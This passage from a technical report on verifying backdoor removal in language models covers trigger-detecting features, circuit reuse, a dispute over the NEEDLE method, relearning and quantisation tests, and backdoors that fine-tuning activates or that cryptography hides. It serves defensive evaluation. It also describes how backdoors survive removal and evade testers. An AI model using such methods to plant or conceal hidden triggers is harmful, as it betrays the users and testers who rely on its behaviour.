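The coefficient could also be high partly because D is a modified copy of A, regardless of the backdoor. C comes from a separate training run, so its neuron 17 need not have the same function as neuron 17 in A. Calculating the coefficient for neurons that don't respond to the trigger would show how much of it is due to D being copied from A.

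### Features that detect the trigger but don't control the output

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation x into smaller pieces,

x ≈ c + Σ h_j d_j,

where c is a constant vector, each d_j is a fixed direction called a feature, and only a few of the strengths h_j are above zero for any one token. A tester can look for features that switch on when the trigger appears.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Forensics* with the harmless French and German backdoors in Gaperon, a family of English-French models. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make the models continue an English text in French, and another three-word trigger makes them continue in German. They graded each feature by how well it separated the trigger's last token from tokens in ordinary text and in translation requests. The grade, F1, combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. They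 then set the best features to zero on triggered prompts and, in a separate test, added them on prompts without a trigger.

At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found perfect detectors in the attention outputs, in the feed-forward outputs and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. Only the residual-stream features had much control over the language:

- Adding a residual-stream feature made up to 89% of ordinary prompts continue in French, compared with at most 2% for attention or feed-forward features.
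- Setting the selected residual-stream features to zero cut French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.
- In one autoencoder trained on attention outputs, a feature had an F1 of 1.0, but adding features produced French only 1% of the time and zeroing them had no effect.

If a feature still detects the trigger after backdoor removal, the model still recognises the trigger but may be no closer to carrying out the payload. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, for example, agents announced a trigger but took no harmful action.

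Finding no such feature is weak evidence of removal, because the result depends on the autoencoder. For the same language model, the best French detector at layer 26 had an F1 of 0.30 when about 0.02% of the autoencoder's training data contained triggers, and 0.87 when about 1% did. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately increase its share of the training data.

Failing to produce the payload by adding features is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, too. Zeroing features at layer 15 reduced German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding features from the same set of autoencoders never produced German. Adding a feature from an autoencoder trained without any triggers produced German 93% of the time. That feature may be the one the model uses whenever it writes German, in which case a clean model would have one as well.

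### Triggers that reuse ordinary language circuits

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether the Gaperon triggers have their own circuits. They gave the models English passages followed by fake triggers, which were Latin words with the same number of tokens as the real ones. They then replaced each attention head's output with its average output on the real trigger, as in the repeat of Yu and colleagues' experiment, but measured the probability of the first word of a French continuation. To find the heads that normally encode the language of a text, they repeated the procedure without triggers, using averages from French passages.

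The researchers compared the ten strongest heads from each procedure. Across three model sizes and both target languages, the two lists shared three to six heads. This gives a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.18 to 0.43. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01.

A detector that searches for unusual components may miss this kind of backdoor, because many of the components the backdoor uses are ordinary. If the heads it shares with language processing are active in a purified model, the model may just be processing French. Deleting those heads as a precaution could damage the model's French or German. However, four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads, so some of the mechanism may still be specific to the trigger.

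Lasnier and colleagues also deleted the shared heads. This made German continuations harder for the models to predict, with and without the trigger, but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, so a head that can carry the signal isn't always necessary. The researchers suggest that French is a default for these models because it was so common in training.

They leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse ordinary circuits. Kim and colleagues' measurements suggest that this depends on the payload. On Gemma, the cosine similarity between b and the nearest combination of four refusal directions averaged 0.62 for the refusal backdoor, 0.40 for the insult backdoor and 0.19 for the secret-key backdoor. The secret-key backdoor may reuse the circuits for writing code, so its low similarity doesn't mean that it has its own circuits.

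### Restoring the old direction

A tester can check whether a direction still matters by putting it back. The tester calculates b on the poisoned model, then runs the purified model on ordinary prompts and changes its activations to

h′ = h + sb,

where s is the size of the trigger's original effect along b. If the payload returns, the later layers can still turn this signal into the payload, and removal has only stopped the trigger from sending it. Projection could easily have this result, because it edits the matrices that write to the residual stream and leaves alone those that read from it.

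The test also requires adding the same vector to a control model that never had a backdoor. The vector b for the insult backdoor makes the word "stupid" more likely, so it may produce insults even in the control model. The secret key is a better payload for this test, as it is in searches for triggers.

A second control is to repeat the test with random directions, because any large disturbance can change a model's behaviour. Kim and colleagues did this for their refusal directions but not for the backdoor direction. Removing the main refusal direction from Gemma's activations reduced refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 48%. Removing the same amount along three random directions reduced them to between 73% and 92%, so part of the drop came from the disturbance itself.

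The payload may also fail to return because the tester chose the wrong layer or strength. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), adding the backdoor direction to clean images and subtracting it from triggered ones had only a partial effect. The direction did matter, because removing it from the weights almost always eliminated the backdoor. However, the researchers had not tuned the strength of the addition or tried several layers at once.

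### NEEDLE and the conflict over it

Kim and colleagues plotted activations before and after NEEDLE, with b on one axis and the refusal directions on the other. For the refusal backdoor, they report that activations with and without the trigger became "indistinguishable", while harmful prompts kept their refusal component. For the insult backdoor, the two groups came together along b, but the triggered activations kept a slightly larger refusal component. That backdoor's ASR was 3%.

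Agreement along b is weaker evidence than it appears. NEEDLE edits the weights to remove b, so the agreement mostly confirms that the edit worked as designed. Recalculating the difference of means on the purified model, and comparing it with the difference in a clean model, would show whether the trigger now has an effect in some other direction.

Fu and Gao later built their own version of NEEDLE for rank-8 adapters on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The exact trigger still worked on 7 of 12 prompts (58.3%, 95% interval 32% to 81%). On their larger test sets, which include other suffixes, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 60.4% to 27.5% and from 70.3% to 33.5%. One pass of relearning then raised the ASR on the 12 prompts to 100%.

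Fu and Gao attribute the failure to overlap between the backdoor direction and the direction that NEEDLE is supposed to protect. The two can be similar because an adapter's B matrix has only eight directions. The squared cosine between them averaged 0.547, so Fu and Gao calculate that shielding the protected direction also preserved about 55% of the backdoor direction.

But the two experiments differed in several ways.

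| | Kim and colleagues | Fu and Gao |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 4 and 12 billion parameters | 0.5 billion |
| Weights edited | Full output matrices in layers 12 to 34 | The adapter's B matrices |
| Directions protected | Four for refusal | One for ordinary adapter output |
| Backdoor direction estimated from | Average difference over the model's answers | Main variation in the difference over prompts |

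Adapters alone can't explain the conflict. Kim and colleagues planted most of their backdoors with rank-8 adapters too, but they edited matrices with far more than eight output directions. NEEDLE also worked on two models with fully fine-tuned weights, where it reduced the ASR from 100% to 5% and 2%.

The formulas differ as well. Let u be the part of b at right angles to the protected directions. Kim and colleagues change a weight matrix W to

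W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², this makes bᵀW′ exactly zero however large the overlap is. The formula in Fu and Gao's analysis removes only what lies along u:

W′ = W − u(uᵀW) / ‖u‖².

Suppose the protected direction is (1, 0), b is (0.8, 0.6), and the trigger changes a layer's output by (8, 6), which is 10 units along b. Then u = (0, 0.6). Fu and Gao's formula leaves (8, 0), which still has 6.4 units along b, while Kim and colleagues' formula gives (8, −10.7), which has none. Both formulas keep the first number, which is protected, at 8. The leftover 55% therefore comes from Fu and Gao's formula, not the one Kim and colleagues published.

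This doesn't prove that the original NEEDLE would have worked on Fu and Gao's adapters. In the example, it lengthens the output change from 10 units to 13.3, and the correction grows with the overlap. In Kim and colleagues' results, NEEDLE did worst on the refusal backdoors, where the overlap was largest, with an ASR of up to 15.5% on Qwen. Running their published code on Fu and Gao's adapters would show how much of the failure comes from the formula and how much from the setting.

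Kim and colleagues left relearning for future work, so their paper doesn't conflict with Fu and Gao's on that point. Fu and Gao's rebound started from an ASR of 58%, which is little evidence of how a model with an ASR of 2% would respond. Yang and colleagues found in a vision-language model that removing directions doesn't always lead to an immediate full rebound.

### Reading internal and behavioural results together

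In the table, "trigger effect" means a difference inside the purified model beyond the one in a control model.

| Inside the model | In behavioural tests | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger effect found | No payload, relearning no faster than the control | Consistent with erasure, for the triggers and layers tested |
| No trigger effect found | Payload appears, or relearning is faster | The backdoor remains and the internal check missed it |
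| Restoring b produces the payload only in the purified model | No payload | Suppression |
| Restoring b produces the payload in the control too | No payload | An ordinary ability, and no evidence of a backdoor |
| Trigger effect found, but interventions change nothing | No payload, relearning no faster | A trace with no known consequence |
| Trigger effect found, but interventions change nothing | No payload, relearning is faster | Suppression, with the important part somewhere else |

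When behavioural and internal results disagree, the behavioural result should usually decide, because a model that produces the payload has a working backdoor whatever its activations look like. An internal trace with no known consequence, such as recognition of three odd Latin words, is compatible with erasure as defined here, which requires only that the model be no closer to the backdoor than a control.

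To show that a remaining trace of the trigger has no effect, a tester has to check the whole model, not just one layer. At layer 31 of the larger Gaperon model, Antoun and colleagues found a feature that fired on 95% of triggered prompts and mostly promoted common French words. A standard gradient-based estimate identified the top features at that layer as causes of the switch to French. But adding them to ordinary prompts produced French at most 3% of the time, and setting them to zero on triggered prompts left the rate of French at 77%, up from 71%. The features probably reflected a choice of language already made in earlier layers. A tester who examined only that layer would have found a trace that had no effect, even though the model's backdoor still worked.

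## A combined removal test and what a pass leaves uncertain

Scoring rules, trigger variants, relearning tests and internal checks each catch surviving backdoors that the others miss. No standard protocol combines them. The one below uses published parts, but nobody has yet tried them together.

| Step | Purpose | Main cost | The model fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and the controls | Gives "no closer to the backdoor" a measurable meaning | Training clean models and putting them through the same removal | Nothing can fail here, but without suitable controls the tester can't claim erasure |
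| 2. Score behaviour as well as exact output | Catches reworded payloads and new errors | A judge model and a sample checked by hand | The trigger changes its answers more than it changes the controls' answers |
| 3. Try families of variants, some withheld | Catches removal that works for only one string | Writing the variants and reading thousands of short answers | Any variant produces the payload more often than in the controls, and does so again on new prompts |
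| 4. Relearn over a grid of budgets | Catches a backdoor that no longer affects the output | Dozens of short training runs | It relearns the backdoor faster than the controls at any budget |
| 5. Run one correlational and one causal internal check | Catches a mechanism that has only lost its input | Access to activations and a few hundred prompts | Restoring the old backdoor direction brings back the payload in this model but not in the controls |
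| 6. Repeat after deployment changes | Catches removal that doesn't survive ordinary use | Steps 2 and 3 again for every format | The payload returns in any format |

Step 5, the correlational check, compares how much the trigger changes activations in the purified model and in the controls. A difference warrants a closer look but isn't a failure by itself. A failure in any other step refutes a claim of erasure, so a tester can start with the steps that need the least compute and stop at the first failure.

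### Claims, controls and margins

For the capitals model, the claim might be that at both 16-bit and 4-bit precision, the purified model is no closer than a clean one to agreeing with wrong guesses when a prompt contains "Quartz ledger:" or a variant. The tester writes down this claim and the threshold for each step before seeing any results.

The controls should share the purified model's clean training data and removal method, and there should be several, because clean models also differ from each other. A company that downloaded its model may not have the data to build such controls. It can fine-tune the original base model on similar data instead, but some of the differences it finds may be unrelated to the backdoor.

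The tester should also run every check on the poisoned model before removal. If a check can't find the backdoor there, passing it afterwards is no evidence that the backdoor is gone. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that backdoor defences made 2 successful detections in 10 experiments on full-precision models and none in 10 after the weights were reduced to 8 bits each. The paper attributes the difference to the lower precision, but a gap of two detections could easily be chance. Four of the defences had found nothing at full precision either, so their failure at 8 bits doesn't show that lower precision made them worse.

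To claim erasure is to claim that the purified model behaves like the control, and a small test can easily miss a difference between them. If the purified model produces the payload on 4 of 12 prompts and the control on 1 of 12, chance could explain the gap. The tester should therefore choose a margin, such as 5 percentage points, and pass the model only if the upper confidence bound on the difference is below that margin, which no model could achieve with 12 prompts.

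### Choosing and withholding variants

The survey by Zhou and colleagues is a useful source of variant families, listing triggers based on characters, words, whole sentences, syntax, meaning, style and punctuation, as well as triggers spread over several turns of a conversation. Raghuram and colleagues also tested synonyms and tried triggers on a related task. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", a tester could misspell a word, use one word alone, replace "ledger" with "notebook", change the colon, or put the phrase in an earlier message.

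Someone other than the defender should choose some of the variants and keep them secret. Otherwise the defender can train on the test strings, and a low attack success rate (ASR) may reflect only a longer list of memorised strings. If the model fails and the defender tries again after seeing the results, the tester needs new variants.

### What zero successes can prove

Suppose a purified model produces the payload with probability p on each of n independent prompts. The chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% one-sided upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

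p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The table gives the bound for the sizes of Fu and Gao's three test sets. The last column counts only the instructions, in case the suffixes make no difference.

| Result | Upper bound if all prompts are independent | Cautious upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 (12 instructions) | 22% | 22% |
| 0 of 240 (12 instructions, 20 suffixes) | 1.2% | 22% |
| 0 of 1,000 (50 instructions, 20 suffixes) | 0.3% | 5.8% |

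These bounds are slightly lower than the two-sided intervals in earlier sections, which allow for error in both directions.

The bounds for 240 and 1,000 prompts apply only to the average ASR over the 20 suffix variants. If one variant always sets off the backdoor and the others never do, the average is only 5%, but an attacker who knows that variant succeeds every time. Testers should therefore report the worst variant's ASR beside the mean. With 12 prompts per variant, a result of 0 of 240 still allows the worst variant to have an ASR of up to 22%. Lowering that bound to 3% takes about 100 prompts per variant, or 2,000 in all.

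The worst of many variants can also look bad by luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 variants on 12 prompts each, and every variant has a true success rate of 2%. At least one success in the 240 prompts is almost certain, and a single success in 12 gives that variant a measured rate of 8%. The tester should try the worst variant again on new prompts before failing the model.

Untested variants add a separate uncertainty that more prompts don't reduce. If the tester draws 20 variants at random from a family and none works, up to 14% of the family could still work, by the same formula with n = 20. This bound doesn't apply if the tester chose the 20 by hand.

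### Quantisation

Users often quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. The simplest method replaces each weight w with

ŵ = s · round(w / s),

where s is the step size. In an example from *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), the largest weight is 200, which makes the step about 1.6 with 8 bits and 25 with 4 bits. If removal changes a weight from 30 to 34, the 8-bit value changes too, but the 4-bit value is 25 both before and after. If this happens to most weights, the 4-bit purified model is nearly identical to the 4-bit poisoned model.

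According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), unlearning is at risk from quantization because it typically uses small learning rates, which keep the weights close to their old values. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that two standard unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-1B moved only 0.7% and 0.9% of the updated weights by at least half a 4-bit step.

Those percentages understate how many weights differ after rounding, because a small change can push a weight near a boundary across it. In the example above, changing a weight from 37 to 38 raises its 4-bit value from 25 to 50. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries and each moves by a tenth of a step, about a tenth of them will cross one. A tester therefore can't judge from the size of the changes whether quantisation will undo a removal, and can find out only by testing the quantised model.

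*DurableUn* (2026) compared seven unlearning methods on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, with the weights of LoRA adapters rounded to 4 bits. The method that forgot best was also the most fragile. Models whose adapters had been merged into the base weights before rounding behaved differently, so a tester should use the same files that users will run.

These experiments involved forgotten facts, not backdoors. A removal method that makes small changes to many weights should face the same risk, while one that makes large changes to a few may not.

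An attacker can also make quantisation the trigger. Many sets of full-precision weights round to the same quantised model, so weights that behave well can round to a model that doesn't. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, built translation models that never confused friendly and hostile forces in tests at full precision, but swapped them in up to 85% of cases after quantisation. The effect varied with the quantisation method and the model, so a model that passes with one method may still fail with another. The models had only about 1.2 to 1.3 billion parameters, and the military messages were synthetic.

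### An invented example

Suppose a company uses overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT) on the capitals model, training it to answer correctly after "Quartz ledger:". A tester builds three clean controls, puts them through the same training, and sets a margin of 5 points. To test relearning, the tester trains each of the four models on 2, 10 and 50 poisoned examples, with three random seeds for each number, which takes 36 runs. All figures below are invented.

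| Check | Poisoned model | Purified model | Each control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger: agrees with the wrong guess | 96 of 96 | 0 of 96 | 0 or 1 of 96 | Pass |
| Exact trigger: answer changes in any way | 90 of 96 | 4 of 96 | 2 to 5 of 96 | Pass |
| 20 withheld variants: average | 38% | 1.9% | 0.2% to 0.4% | See next row |
| Worst variant ("Quartz" alone) | 95 of 96 | 30 of 96 | 0 to 2 of 96 | Fail |
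| ASR after relearning from 10 examples | 100% | 5% | 4% to 7% | Pass |
| Restoring the old direction: agrees with the wrong guess | 97% | 61% | 55% to 66% | Uninformative |
| Exact trigger at 4-bit precision | 96 of 96 | 11 of 96 | 0 or 1 of 96 | Fail |

On 96 new questions, "Quartz" alone works 28 times, so its high rate was not luck. The average of 1.9% would have hidden it.

Passing the relearning test is weak evidence of removal after OSFT, because OSFT trains against the same phrase. Restoring the old direction is uninformative because it also works on the controls.

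The company has suppressed the model's response to the exact trigger at 16-bit precision, but its claim to have erased the backdoor is false. It should not release a 4-bit version.

The company then adds prompts containing each word on its own to the training data and trains for longer. The tester writes 20 new variants and builds new controls, which also go through the longer training. This time the exact trigger fails on all 96 questions at both precisions, and no variant succeeds more than once in 96. Relearning is no faster than in the controls at any budget.

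The upper bound is now 3.1% for the exact trigger and about 5% for a variant with one successful attack. The tester can report that the results are consistent with erasure for these variant families, precisions and relearning budgets. This depends on the behavioural and relearning tests, because the causal check is still uninformative.

### From results to conclusions

The table gives the strongest conclusion that each pattern of results supports.

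| Pattern of results | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|
| A check doesn't find the backdoor in the poisoned model | The check doesn't work here, and passing it counts for nothing |
| The exact payload is gone, but the trigger still changes answers more than in the controls | Removal changed the payload and left an effect of the trigger |
| The exact trigger passes, but a withheld variant fails | The backdoor still works |
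| All outputs pass, but relearning is faster than in the controls | Suppression |
| The model passes at full precision, but the payload returns after quantisation | Suppression, and the quantised model is unsafe |
| The payload is equally common in the purified model and the controls | No evidence that the backdoor survives |
| Everything passes, but there is no suitable control | A low ASR for the tested triggers, and no conclusion about erasure |
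| Everything passes with suitable controls | Consistent with erasure for the tested triggers, budgets and formats |

Even with the result in the last row, the model could still contain several kinds of backdoor.

### Triggers outside the tested families

A tester who varies only the text will never find a trigger that lies in the speaker's voice. *You Are the Trigger* describes speech models that misbehave when they hear one particular person. The attack needed as little as two minutes of that person's real speech, supplemented with synthetic speech. Two of the models then produced the payload on 90% and 97% of new recordings of the target, with false trigger rates of 1.7% and 0% for other speakers. A tester using other voices would therefore almost never set off the backdoor.

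Clean fine-tuning removed this backdoor, so a defender could have removed it without finding the trigger, but could not have confirmed that it was gone.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

An attacker can also train a model to behave normally until a later user fine-tunes it on harmless data. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) made such models by simulating a user's fine-tuning during the attack. In one experiment the payload was a fast-food brand name, and the table gives the share of answers that contained it.

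| User's training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Code | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |

Unattacked models never exceeded 0.1% after the same training, so the behaviour came from the attack. The researchers also made the payload depend on a keyword. In that case, the user's fine-tuning creates a working backdoor that did not show in the released model, whether or not the keyword was present.

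According to *Dormant Backdoor*, recent attacks of this kind assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the user's data. Gloaguen and colleagues' attack didn't need that knowledge. It worked best when the attacker simulated training on general instructions, and much less well when the simulated data matched the user's.

A tester can look for such behaviour by fine-tuning the purified model on harmless data and repeating steps 2 and 3, alongside a control model that gets the same training. The control is essential when the payload is compliance with harmful requests, because ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals even without a backdoor. Training on mathematics raised compliance from 4% to 24% in a normal 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 3% to 95% in the attacked one.

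One fine-tuning run isn't enough, though. Gloaguen and colleagues' results vary a great deal with the user's fine-tuning choices, although they call their attack robust to them. On the Llama-3.2-1B model, the brand name appeared in fewer than 5% of answers at three of the four learning rates tested. On medical questions, training a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights lowered the rate from 44% to 9%. An attacker needs only some users to activate the behaviour, but a tester who tries one dataset and one learning rate could easily miss it. The researchers suggest quantising the model or adding noise to its weights, which take less compute, to bring the behaviour out. They tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters.

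### Backdoors that cryptography hides

A digital signature is a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can build a signature check into any classifier, so that an input with a valid signature gets the attacker's label. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who can only query the backdoored classifier has no efficient way to find even one input on which its output differs from the original's. The model would therefore pass any number of tests with withheld variants. They also showed that such a backdoor can survive further training.

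A tester who can read the weights might notice the signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in two simple kinds of network built on random features, a backdoor can be hidden even from a tester with full access to the weights and training data.

These proofs don't carry over easily to language models. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the result for testers who can read the weights covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which isn't true of pretrained models. A later construction covers language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

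*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the theory to deep networks. Its clean and backdoored weights have almost the same probability distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. However, the network's first layer must be random and stay frozen during training. The backdoor also lets the attacker find very different inputs that get nearly the same output, rather than use a trigger to deliver a payload. The researchers add that in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider can find stronger adversarial examples than the attacker can with the key, so a backdoor can be undetectable without giving its owner any advantage.

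Most backdoors in this report came from poisoned training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that these backdoors can't have the same protection if the secret rule enters training only through the labels. Suppose an attacker labels m inputs as triggered or not triggered, trains on them, and gets a model that responds correctly to new inputs. The model has then learned the rule from m labelled examples, and a defender with m such examples can run the same training to learn it too. An attacker can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn.

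Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers. The trigger depended on the number at one secret position in the easy version and on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers in the hard version. The table shows the share of new inputs that each side classified correctly, where 50% is chance.

| Secret rule | Attacker's models | Defender's models |
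|---|---|---|
| One position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

The theorem is of limited help to a tester because it assumes that the defender already has examples labelled as triggered, and someone looking for an unknown backdoor has none. Kaneko obtained usable labels from an existing trigger-search method, but that search was given the exact payload. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly.

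### Removal without detection

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To find 3 + 4, the user picks a random number, say 2, and asks the program for 3 + 2, 4 − 2, and the sum of those two answers. The random number cancels out, so the result should be 7. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a wrong final answer very unlikely, even if the program always gets 3 + 4 itself wrong.

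Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work when the correct answers are close to certain simple functions, including linear functions and polynomials. Nobody knows how to apply these methods to a language model, because the answer to a question about Peru can't be calculated from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. Their standard for success is close to this report's definition of erasure, since the repaired model must be essentially the same as one produced independently of the suspect model.

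### Estimating rare behaviours

A payload may also survive at a rate too low for the test to detect. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains, if a behaviour's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n outputs will almost always contain no instance of it. Finding none then doesn't show whether the probability is one in ten billion or billions of times smaller.

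Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by measuring the probability p that it produces the behaviour. For a fixed payload, a tester can calculate p from the model's token probabilities without sampling any answers. The researchers convert each p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that for high scores, the share S(ψ) of prompts that score above ψ follows

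log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, the score that about one prompt in n will exceed. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in n multiplies log p by the same factor.

Here is an invented example in which that factor is two thirds.

| Number of prompts | Highest expected probability of the payload | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
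| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have recorded an ASR of zero. But among a million prompts, the one most likely to produce the payload would do so about once in 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and assumed that later prompts would be of the same kind as those tested.

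A backdoor violates that assumption, because the attacker deliberately sends an unusual prompt. If no tested prompt resembles the trigger, the scores can't be used to predict what the trigger will do. The method may be more useful within a family of variants. For example, a tester could generate 1,000 random misspellings of "Quartz ledger:", calculate the payload's probability for each, and forecast the highest probability among a million misspellings. This could still miss a single misspelling that works far better than the pattern in the sample suggests.

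### From small models to large ones

Most of the experiments behind this test used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to larger ones. In the survey by Li, Liu and colleagues, attack strength didn't rise or fall steadily with model size. Earlier work had found backdoors that spread almost perfectly between languages in larger models, but these did not spread at all in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. A tester who checked only a small model would have missed the cross-language variants. Some attacks that edit weights directly worked on older models but had less effect on recent ones.

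The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor may vary less with model size. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that this number stays roughly constant in fine-tuning, for both open and closed models. But that result is about planting backdoors, and is little evidence of how easily a removed one returns. A tester still has to find a useful relearning budget for each model by checking how fast that model's controls learn.

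Backdoors planted by researchers may also be easier to remove than real ones. Researchers often use a simple trigger and a short round of fine-tuning, whereas an attacker can try published removal methods and tests first and release only a backdoor that survives them.

A tester can measure part of this uncertainty by planting known backdoors in the large model itself. For example, the tester could plant 20 backdoors of different kinds, each in its own copy of the model, suppress them with a weak method, and count how many the combined test catches. This would take a lot of compute, since each copy needs its own removal and relearning runs. If the test caught all 20, it could still miss up to 14% of backdoors of the same kinds, and its miss rate on backdoors planted by an attacker who had studied the test would remain unknown.
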